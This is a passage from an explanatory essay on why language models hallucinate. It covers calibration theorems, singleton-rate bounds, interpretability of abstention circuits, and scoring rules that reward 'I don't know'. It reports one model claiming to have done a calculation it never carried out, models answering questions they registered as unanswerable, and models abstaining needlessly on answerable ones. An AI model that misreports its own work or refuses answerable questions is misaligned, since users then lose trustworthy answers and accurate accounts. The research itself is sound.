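- **|*V*|/|*E*|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For a question about one birthday, it is 2/364, because the correct date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are errors. If questions differ, the theorem uses the largest number of valid answers to any question and the smallest number of errors.
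- **δ** (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's own writing has a probability above 1/|*E*|, and how much of the real text does.

The proof takes five steps. We can call a statement "likely" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "unlikely" otherwise.

1. A likely error causes the model to make a mistake in the test. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes a likely error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. Likely errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as they add to the misclassification rate.
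2. The model's only other test mistakes are valid statements that it finds unlikely. Real text makes up half of the test, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of real text that is unlikely.
3. The model's own writing contains about the same share of unlikely statements as real text does. The two shares differ by δ.
4. Few of the unlikely statements it writes can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and it writes each unlikely one with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its writing, and the remaining unlikely statements are errors.
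5. Adding the likely errors to the unlikely ones gives the inequality.

Three hypothetical models answer a question about a woman whose birthday was missing from their training data. Real text about her birthday always gives the date, which isn't 1 January.

| What the model does | δ | Floor from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names each of the 365 dates equally often | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
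| Always says 1 January | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

The first model assigns every date a low probability, so it misclassifies all of the valid items and none of the errors. Its misclassification rate is one half, and the floor is 1 − 2/364. The other two models aren't bound by this floor because their output is nothing like real text about her, but only one of them avoids errors. A model has to be badly calibrated in this sense to avoid hallucinating about her birthday, but bad calibration doesn't guarantee that it will.

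### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining penalises a model for giving real text a low probability. Suppose that likely statements make up 60% of the real text but only 50% of the model's writing, a gap (δ) of 0.1. Multiplying the probability of every likely statement by 1.5, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, raises the model's share to 60%. This change reduces the average penalty, so training tends to make it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the average penalty as the multiplier begins to move away from 1. If δ isn't zero, a model flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment can still reduce its penalty.

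A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero even if it had learned nothing. Anyone with the training text and samples from the model can also estimate δ by comparing how often likely statements appear in each.

This kind of calibration differs from a weather forecaster's. A post-trained model can have a large δ, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, and still report its confidence accurately when asked. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats hallucination as a form of miscalibration, which is compatible with the theorem. If we take a flat statement to express full confidence, a model that flatly states a 1-in-365 guess is overconfident, even if its δ is zero.

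The evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated is indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that this measures confidence in the options A to D, whereas their theorem is about the facts a model writes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* cites a finding that models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters accumulate errors at similar rates while writing, so the larger ones are no better calibrated. It isn't clear how this affects δ, which concerns a single threshold, but it is a reason to treat δ = 0 as an idealisation. Any δ above zero lowers the floor that the theorem guarantees.

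### Counting the birthdays that appear once

To get a figure from the theorem, we need to know how often people ask about facts that the training data left out. We can't count those facts, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they come up, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. Turing would estimate a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. To see why, suppose we pick one of the 100 sightings at random and pretend it came last. Its species would have been new to her only if she saw it once, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings. Statisticians call the chance of seeing something new the missing mass.

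Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has a set of possible answers, one of which is correct, and the correct answers are random and independent, so knowing one person's birthday says nothing about another's. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the *N* training examples answers it. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. For any way of training a model on those examples, there is at least a 99% probability that

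error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The proof uses the fact that a trained model cannot depend on an answer its training data never gave. We can therefore imagine drawing the woman's birthday at random after training. However the model judges the 365 dates, it will on average do no better than a coin toss in the validity test for her, so its misclassification rate on such questions is about one half. The factor of 2 in the first theorem turns this into an error rate close to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The square-root term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

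Suppose that *N* is 100 million and that 20% of the examples are singletons. Then 2/364 is about 0.005, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* is about 0.015. If δ is 0, the model gets at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 of its answers about birthdays wrong, or about 18%. The bound is much less informative for smaller training sets, even with the same share of singletons:

| Training examples (*N*) | Allowance for bad luck | Floor on the error rate |
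|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (−0.135) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

Below about 330,000 examples the bound is negative, so it says nothing. A model trained on so few examples might still make many errors.

The 18% is a share of all answers about birthdays, assuming each person comes up as often as in the training text. The errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared there. A model with a perfect memory would correctly recall the birthdays that appeared once, which serve only to estimate how often people with missing birthdays come up.

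Kalai and colleagues also show that the floor cannot be raised much. They describe a program that memorises every birthday it has seen and names a random date for everyone else. Its δ is 0, and in the case with 100 million examples its error rate is very likely to be at most 20.1%.

More training data won't necessarily lower this floor. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. New text supplies missing birthdays, but it also introduces people not mentioned before.

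### What escapes the floor

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that the training text repeats often. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, and Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala apply the same reasoning to references. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes, so models should have no statistical need to invent titles. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, which suggests that they have other causes, such as too little capacity to store every title. The theorem therefore doesn't explain some of the errors that have most led people to think hallucination is inevitable.

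The floor also doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule. A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together. Kalai and colleagues attribute failures at such tasks to a poor model rather than missing information. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

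A poor model can also have an error floor that comes from its design. Until the 1990s, many language models chose each word using only the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only "out of". If the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and both beginnings are equally common, it gets at least half of the endings wrong. No amount of training data would help, but a model that uses earlier words too can get all of them right.

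Abstaining is the most important way for a model to avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". Their theorem implies that any model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must be poorly calibrated as measured by δ, so we should want an assistant to be poorly calibrated by this measure.

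We can change the program that memorises birthdays so that it says "I don't know" instead of naming a random date for people it has never read about. It still gives the correct date about 80% of the time, but its hallucination rate falls from about 20% to zero. It loses only its lucky guesses, which were right about once in 1,800 questions. Its δ rises from 0 to about 0.2, just enough to cancel the floor. The changed program is as useful as before and, like the Rote Memorizer, understands nothing. Real models are harder to repair because their memories are inexact, so they can't simply check whether they have seen a birthday.

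The singleton bound also stops applying when a model can look things up. It assumes that a model's answer can't depend on a birthday missing from its training data, which is no longer true if the model can find the obituary. Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training text. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't eliminate hallucination, because a model may still be rewarded for guessing when its search finds nothing.

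### Are all unseen statements alike?

The original version of the theorem assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no independent notion of truth, because it defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If a model learns from Wikipedia, any statement it writes that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This objection applies less to the 2025 version, which allows statements to be valid even if the source never produces them.

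Das and Srivastava also prove that, within the original framework, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. A model that makes any new statements must either spread its probability over many of them, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. It can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it makes no statements beyond those in its training data.

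This is a less serious threat to the engineering view than it sounds. A model can abstain about unknown birthdays, because "I don't know" isn't a new factual statement. For sums, the assumption behind the proof is false, because a model that has learned to add has good reason to think some unseen answers are more likely than others. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination while a model goes on producing new statements, which matters because a model that only repeated its training data would be of limited use.

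Scientific statements are easier to predict from evidence than birthdays, but harder than sums. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, no learning method could make discoveries. They propose a "frontier" of statements that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a one in two chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce about one falsehood for every discovery. If each has a nine in ten chance, the model will make about nine discoveries for every falsehood, but the discoveries will tend to be less ambitious.

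They tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. A developer who removed rare facts to lower the hallucination rate might therefore also get fewer discoveries. However, the trade-off concerns how often a new idea is true, not whether the model presents it honestly. A chemist who says "this compound might work" hasn't hallucinated if it doesn't, and a model can label its conjectures in the same way.

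Unlike birthdays, many facts about the world are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala admit that people who eat the same lunch every day don't fit their assumptions, and that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has only one wording and that people ask about the same things the training text discusses. They expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail.

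*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an algorithm that sees more and more valid examples from an unknown language and has to generate new ones. It proves that algorithms can handle some collections of languages at a higher error rate but not at a lower one. These algorithms must keep generating, so the result, like the theorem about birthdays, doesn't rule out a system that sometimes declines to answer.

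### Testing the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether hallucination increases with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the previous item. They trained these models on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below that share because miscalibration rose too, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide and didn't strictly check its inequality.

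They then deliberately made the models less well calibrated by giving some training examples extra weight. In some cases, repeating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. They also trained T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies, 28% of which appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, and the model remained about as accurate when asked for particular facts. With ordinary training, accuracy continued to improve slightly but hallucination stayed higher.

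These results support the predicted trade-off but don't measure its size in a modern chatbot. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition could also make a model bring up the repeated facts without being asked. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala, so it was not a wholly independent check on their theory.

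*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, invent a code for it when matching terms to a standard catalogue. This doesn't test the theorem, because the study counted how often each concept occurs in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may differ greatly from how often its code appears in the models' training data. The models had also been through post-training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rarity explains every hallucination.

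### Would understanding remove the floor?

The singleton bound is the best support so far for a floor on the hallucination rate, because it applies to questions people ask and gives a figure for the floor. But for the argument from missing understanding to hold, a lack of understanding must also be the cause of the hallucinations.

The proof doesn't assume anything about understanding, transformers or predicting one word at a time. It applies to any system that learns from the same examples and writes text with a small δ. Kalai and Vempala say that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. A biographer who understands what a birthday is would have the same problem if her employer wanted her entries to match the published ones statistically. If 99% of published entries give a date of birth, 99% of hers must too. She would have to make up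 dates for people whose birthdays she can't find, and she would be wrong about as often as the model.

A defender of premise 2 could answer that a person who understood what she was doing would refuse the job and leave the dates out, because she would see that readers take them as fact. That may be true, but leaving them out removes the errors whatever her reason, and the program with the database and the calculator does the same without having a reason.

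Understanding could still matter indirectly, by helping a system tell which birthdays it doesn't know. A database query shows whether a record exists, and a person can often notice that nothing comes to mind. A language model has no list of the facts it has learned, so it would need some other internal sign that an answer is missing.

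## Models that register an unanswerable question and answer anyway

Language models produce internal signs that an answer is missing, but these signs don't always stop them from answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this in ten models and describe the resulting hallucinations as failures of control rather than of knowledge. If even some hallucinations are failures of control, engineers can prevent those by getting models to use information they already have.

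### Earlier evidence that models can detect gaps

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. After seeing a few examples of the task, the models gave well-calibrated estimates. The researchers also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained this way on trivia questions could partly predict its success at arithmetic and programming, though its probabilities there were poorly calibrated.

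Such a model might only have learned which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions partly reflected the model's own abilities.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked instead at how much a model's answers vary. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version of the method, they then calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right variant of a protein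 and sometimes a wrong one. An even split between the two would give an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, a sign that the model may be guessing.

Researchers often score such warnings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect warning scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. However, semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

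Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside the model. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active only for certain inputs. In Google's Gemma 2, they found one feature that responds to names the model can recall facts about and another that responds to unfamiliar names. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activates the first, and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine" activates the second. The same two features also separate familiar from unfamiliar names of films, cities and basketball players.

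These features also affect what the model writes. Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When the researchers turned up the "known" feature, it invented an answer. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, it refused to answer a question about a famous player. The researchers found both features with tools trained on the pretrained version of Gemma, but the features also controlled refusals in the chatbot version. The model apparently developed the signal while learning to predict text, then learned in post-training to use it for refusals.

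Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A name it knows well, such as Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this default. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin because it doesn't know the name and the default stays active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The feature still suppresses the default, and the model makes up an answer.

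### Measuring the choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to explain this choice for unanswerable questions in general, not just questions about unfamiliar names. Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers listed 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated every other word as the beginning of an answer. For a question *x*, they define the commit-abstain margin as

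Δ(*x*) = *z*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) − *z*<sub>a</sub>(*x*),

where *z*<sub>c</sub> is the highest score of any word that begins an answer, and *z*<sub>a</sub> is the highest score of any word that begins an abstention. If the margin is zero or more, the model prefers to answer. In one example, the model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. Because the scores are logarithmic, this means that the likeliest answering word was about 26 times as probable as the likeliest abstaining word. The sign of the margin matched what models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

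The ten models come from five families and have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers gave each model 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable:

- **KUQ** includes questions about unsolved problems and future events, which have no definite answer.
- **SQuAD 2.0** supplies a passage and asks questions about it, some of which the passage doesn't answer.
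- **MuSiQue** requires the model to combine several documents, one of which is sometimes missing.

The margin had a mean AUROC of 0.811, which means that a randomly chosen answerable question has about an 81% chance of having a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The models therefore responded to answerability, but not reliably. On average, they preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also preferred to abstain on about 29% of the questions they could have answered.

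### Turning components up and down

A transformer consists of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a further block that processes the result. The outputs of these components add up, so researchers can work out how much each one contributes to the margin. Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each of the 72 to 87 most promising components in each model. A setting of 0 switches the component off and a setting of 1 leaves it fully on. A program then adjusted the dials, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

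1. It looked for settings that raised the margin on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, it continued with added pressure to turn every dial up. If a dial stayed below 0.5 anyway, the researchers classed its component as abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the settings found in step 1, it continued with added pressure to turn every dial down. If a dial stayed above 0.5 anyway, they classed its component as commitment-promoting.

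Components whose dials just followed the pressure were irrelevant. The others make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Components that promoted commitment tended to come earlier than those that promoted abstention. Even when the model eventually abstained, the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers and fell sharply only in the remaining layers. The researchers conclude that models build up a tendency to answer and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

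They tested this by multiplying the components' outputs by up to three. Amplifying components that promote abstention reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying components that promote commitment had the opposite effects.

The results of removing components fit the account of early commitment and late correction less well. Removing the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although their name suggests that models should have abstained more. The sorting method may explain this, because it classes components by whether they raise the margin more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, regardless of whether they push the model toward answering or abstaining. A component that did nothing on answerable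 questions and lowered the margin by 2 on unanswerable ones would be an excellent abstention signal, but this method would tend to class it as commitment-promoting. The account is therefore less secure than the finding that a small set of components carries much of the signal.

### Reading the signal better than the model does

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether a model should answer, using only the contributions of the components in the model's circuit. The network made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. With an equally small set of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, accuracy was only about 69%.

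Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions. The table shows averages over the ten models, calculated from the published accuracy and recall on a test set in which half the questions were answerable.

| Benchmark | Answered an unanswerable question: margin | Answered an unanswerable question: policy | Abstained needlessly: margin | Abstained needlessly: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
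| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| All three | 30% | 24% | 32% | 13% |

On KUQ, the policy greatly reduced both kinds of mistake, so the models' components contained useful information that their replies didn't reflect. On MuSiQue, the models had been abstaining too often, and the policy more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions they answered. A developer who considers false answers worse than unnecessary refusals could make the policy stricter, but would lose some correct answers.

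The policy also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on the original three benchmarks, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. One likely reason is that ten "I don't know" responses are perfectly consistent, so their low entropy makes an unanswerable question look safe to answer.

### What this means for indifference to truth

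If language models had no sensitivity to truth, we wouldn't expect them to have components that respond to missing information and influence whether they answer. The Glasgow philosophers reject the word "confabulation", which suggests that a model invents things only to fill a gap. But the Claude example is much closer to that description, because a mechanism that normally prevents invented answers had failed.

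Those philosophers could reply that a model can respond to missing information without caring about truth. That reply would defend premise 1 but not premise 2, because the added policy prevented many false answers on KUQ without giving the models any more understanding or concern for truth. The rise in the Bullshit Index after training on customers' approval also suggested that what a model writes can differ from what it represents.

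Some invented answers don't fit this pattern. Anthropic researchers also asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

### Answerability is not truth

Nguyen and colleagues study only unanswerable questions. Their study therefore doesn't cover the chatbots' mistakes about PGGB, since PGGB does stand for something.

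An answer to a question labelled unanswerable can also be true, as the study's two worked examples illustrate. The first asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark classes this as an open research problem, so Llama 3B fails by answering yes. That answer may be overconfident, but it isn't obviously false. In the second, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned. Ministral 3B replies, "Labour's key figures did not return." This reply matches the passage and corrects the question's false premise, but it still counts as a failure to abstain. The 27% is therefore not a hallucination rate, if hallucinating means stating plausible falsehoods as fact.

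A model can also have a clear internal signal and still be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether what it says is true. If so, a model's internal states may look much the same when it repeats a common misconception it has learned as when it states a fact.

### What a program finds inside a model

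A program that reads a model's internal activity may also be picking up something other than answerability. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines SelfAware, one of the two extra benchmarks on which the policy did well. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so their wording differs enough to provide most of the signal on its own. KUQ may have a similar weakness, because questions about the future or unsolved problems are often recognisable from their wording. A policy could learn to recognise that wording without detecting what the model knows. But wording doesn't explain everything, because a program trained to read internal activity still did somewhat better than chance (0.65 to 0.67) on differently constructed questions with false premises.

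Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) reports a worse failure in probes, small programs trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. A probe trained on other subjects classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly. On negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the accuracy of such probes fell to 40.8%, which is worse than chance. Further training that included the original statements and negated sentences about companies raised it only to 52.6%. The probes had learned something that accompanied truth in their training examples, such as being both true and free of negation.

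Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions, because he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that an internal pattern counts as a model's representation of truth only if the model uses it.

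The commit-abstain margin meets this condition better than most probes do, because its sign nearly always matches what the model does. The added policy is more like the forecaster. It learned how to combine the components' contributions from hundreds of labelled questions, and the model may have no way of doing the same. Researchers disagree about how much information the model leaves unused. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) identifies a single pattern of activity that signals unanswerability across several datasets and can be used to make a model abstain more or less often. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that hidden states mostly contain no more information than the model's output does.

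Anyone who claims that models "know" they should abstain has more reason than an engineer to care whether the information belongs to the model or emerges only when a policy combines the contributions. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth could help a system predict text, and they don't think their results show that language models can't do so. They argue that only further research can settle whether models have anything like beliefs.

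### How many errors would remain?

The models in the main experiment are small by the standards of 2026, although the method also worked on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in models trained to reason before answering, which often showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable while reasoning about it but then failed to abstain. These results don't show how often the largest commercial models answer despite such a signal, and those models' abstention rates also depend on what their developers reward.

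Because the signal is imperfect, even a model that used it perfectly would make errors. With the added policy, the small models still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. A stricter policy could reduce that share, but if the model represents answerable and unanswerable questions similarly, the policy can avoid the remaining errors only by rejecting many questions the model could have answered correctly.

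In all five families, though, the larger model's margin separated the questions better than the smaller model's. For example, the AUROC rose from 0.750 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.878 for Gemma 3 12B. These results don't show how far the improvement can continue, but they give no reason to think the small models' remaining errors are unavoidable. Confident, consistent errors are harder to prevent this way because the model may have no internal warning to act on. In that case, it needs better training data or an outside source.

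## Rewarding "I don't know": an experiment and a leaderboard

A model that can tell when it lacks an answer will still tend to guess if its developers reward guessing, and most of the tests they use to compare models reward it. Kalai and colleagues liken language models to students taking a hard exam where a blank answer scores nothing. They propose changing the marking scheme and tested the change on four leading models.

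### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so it should answer whenever *p* is above zero. If it guesses a stranger's birthday at random, it scores an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than it would get by abstaining.

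Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that marks each answer right or wrong and gives abstentions no credit. The model may be unsure which answer will be marked right, but at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests that feature on influential leaderboards. Only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. But "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam separately reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Calibration doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence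 each time is perfectly calibrated.

Results from two OpenAI models show how this marking can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

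### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention still scores zero, a model that answers earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it loses 0.2 points on average and should abstain. A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

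An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in most of their instructions because they found the incentive easier to explain.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In its model guidelines, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Training with a penalty of 1 encourages a model to answer when it is 51% sure, which may be fine for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose.

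### A safety check that lowers accuracy

In February 2026, the researchers tested whether the choice of marking scheme would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard. They used all of the SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question twice, independently.
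2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

The check lowered GPT-5's plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. Subtracting the penalised score from the accuracy gives any model's share of wrong answers, so the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%.

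| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 lost 7 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided 30 wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 correct answers and avoided 19 wrong ones, which raises that threshold to roughly half. But all four models became less accurate, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out.

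The check gave the models no new facts, and there is no reason to think it gave them any understanding. It still removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. This is evidence against the strong form of premise 2, because many of these errors came from how the system used the model's answers.

The remaining errors are harder to remove. When a model gives the same wrong answer twice, the check misses the error, and so would semantic entropy. The check also takes extra compute, since the model has to write two answers and then compare them. Kalai and colleagues chose it because it is simple, and say other techniques are more effective or need less compute.

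### Telling the model how it will score

If a test subtracts points for wrong answers without stating the penalty, the model has to guess how large it is. The researchers therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rules in the question. For example, the question might state that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

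Without the consistency check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised the scores further, to 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Grok 4.

The instruction also helped when there was no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and the instruction to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead on the ordinary test came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

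With open rubrics, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining can't improve the score, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by only one or two points. The comparison shows why the scoring rules should be visible, since a system can switch procedures only if it is given the rules.

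The models generally abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. With a penalty of 3, a model scores below zero only if fewer than 75% of the answers it gives are correct. A model with well-calibrated confidence that followed the instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident would almost never score below zero over thousands of questions.

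An overconfident model may still be more confident in its true answers than in its false ones, and developers can then correct for the overconfidence. So a defender of premise 2 could be wrong to take overconfidence as evidence that language models don't know what they don't know. Suppose a model is right only 75% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. For a task with a penalty of 3, the system should answer only when the model reports at least 95%. This correction fails if no level of reported confidence is reliable enough, or if too few answers reach that level to be useful.

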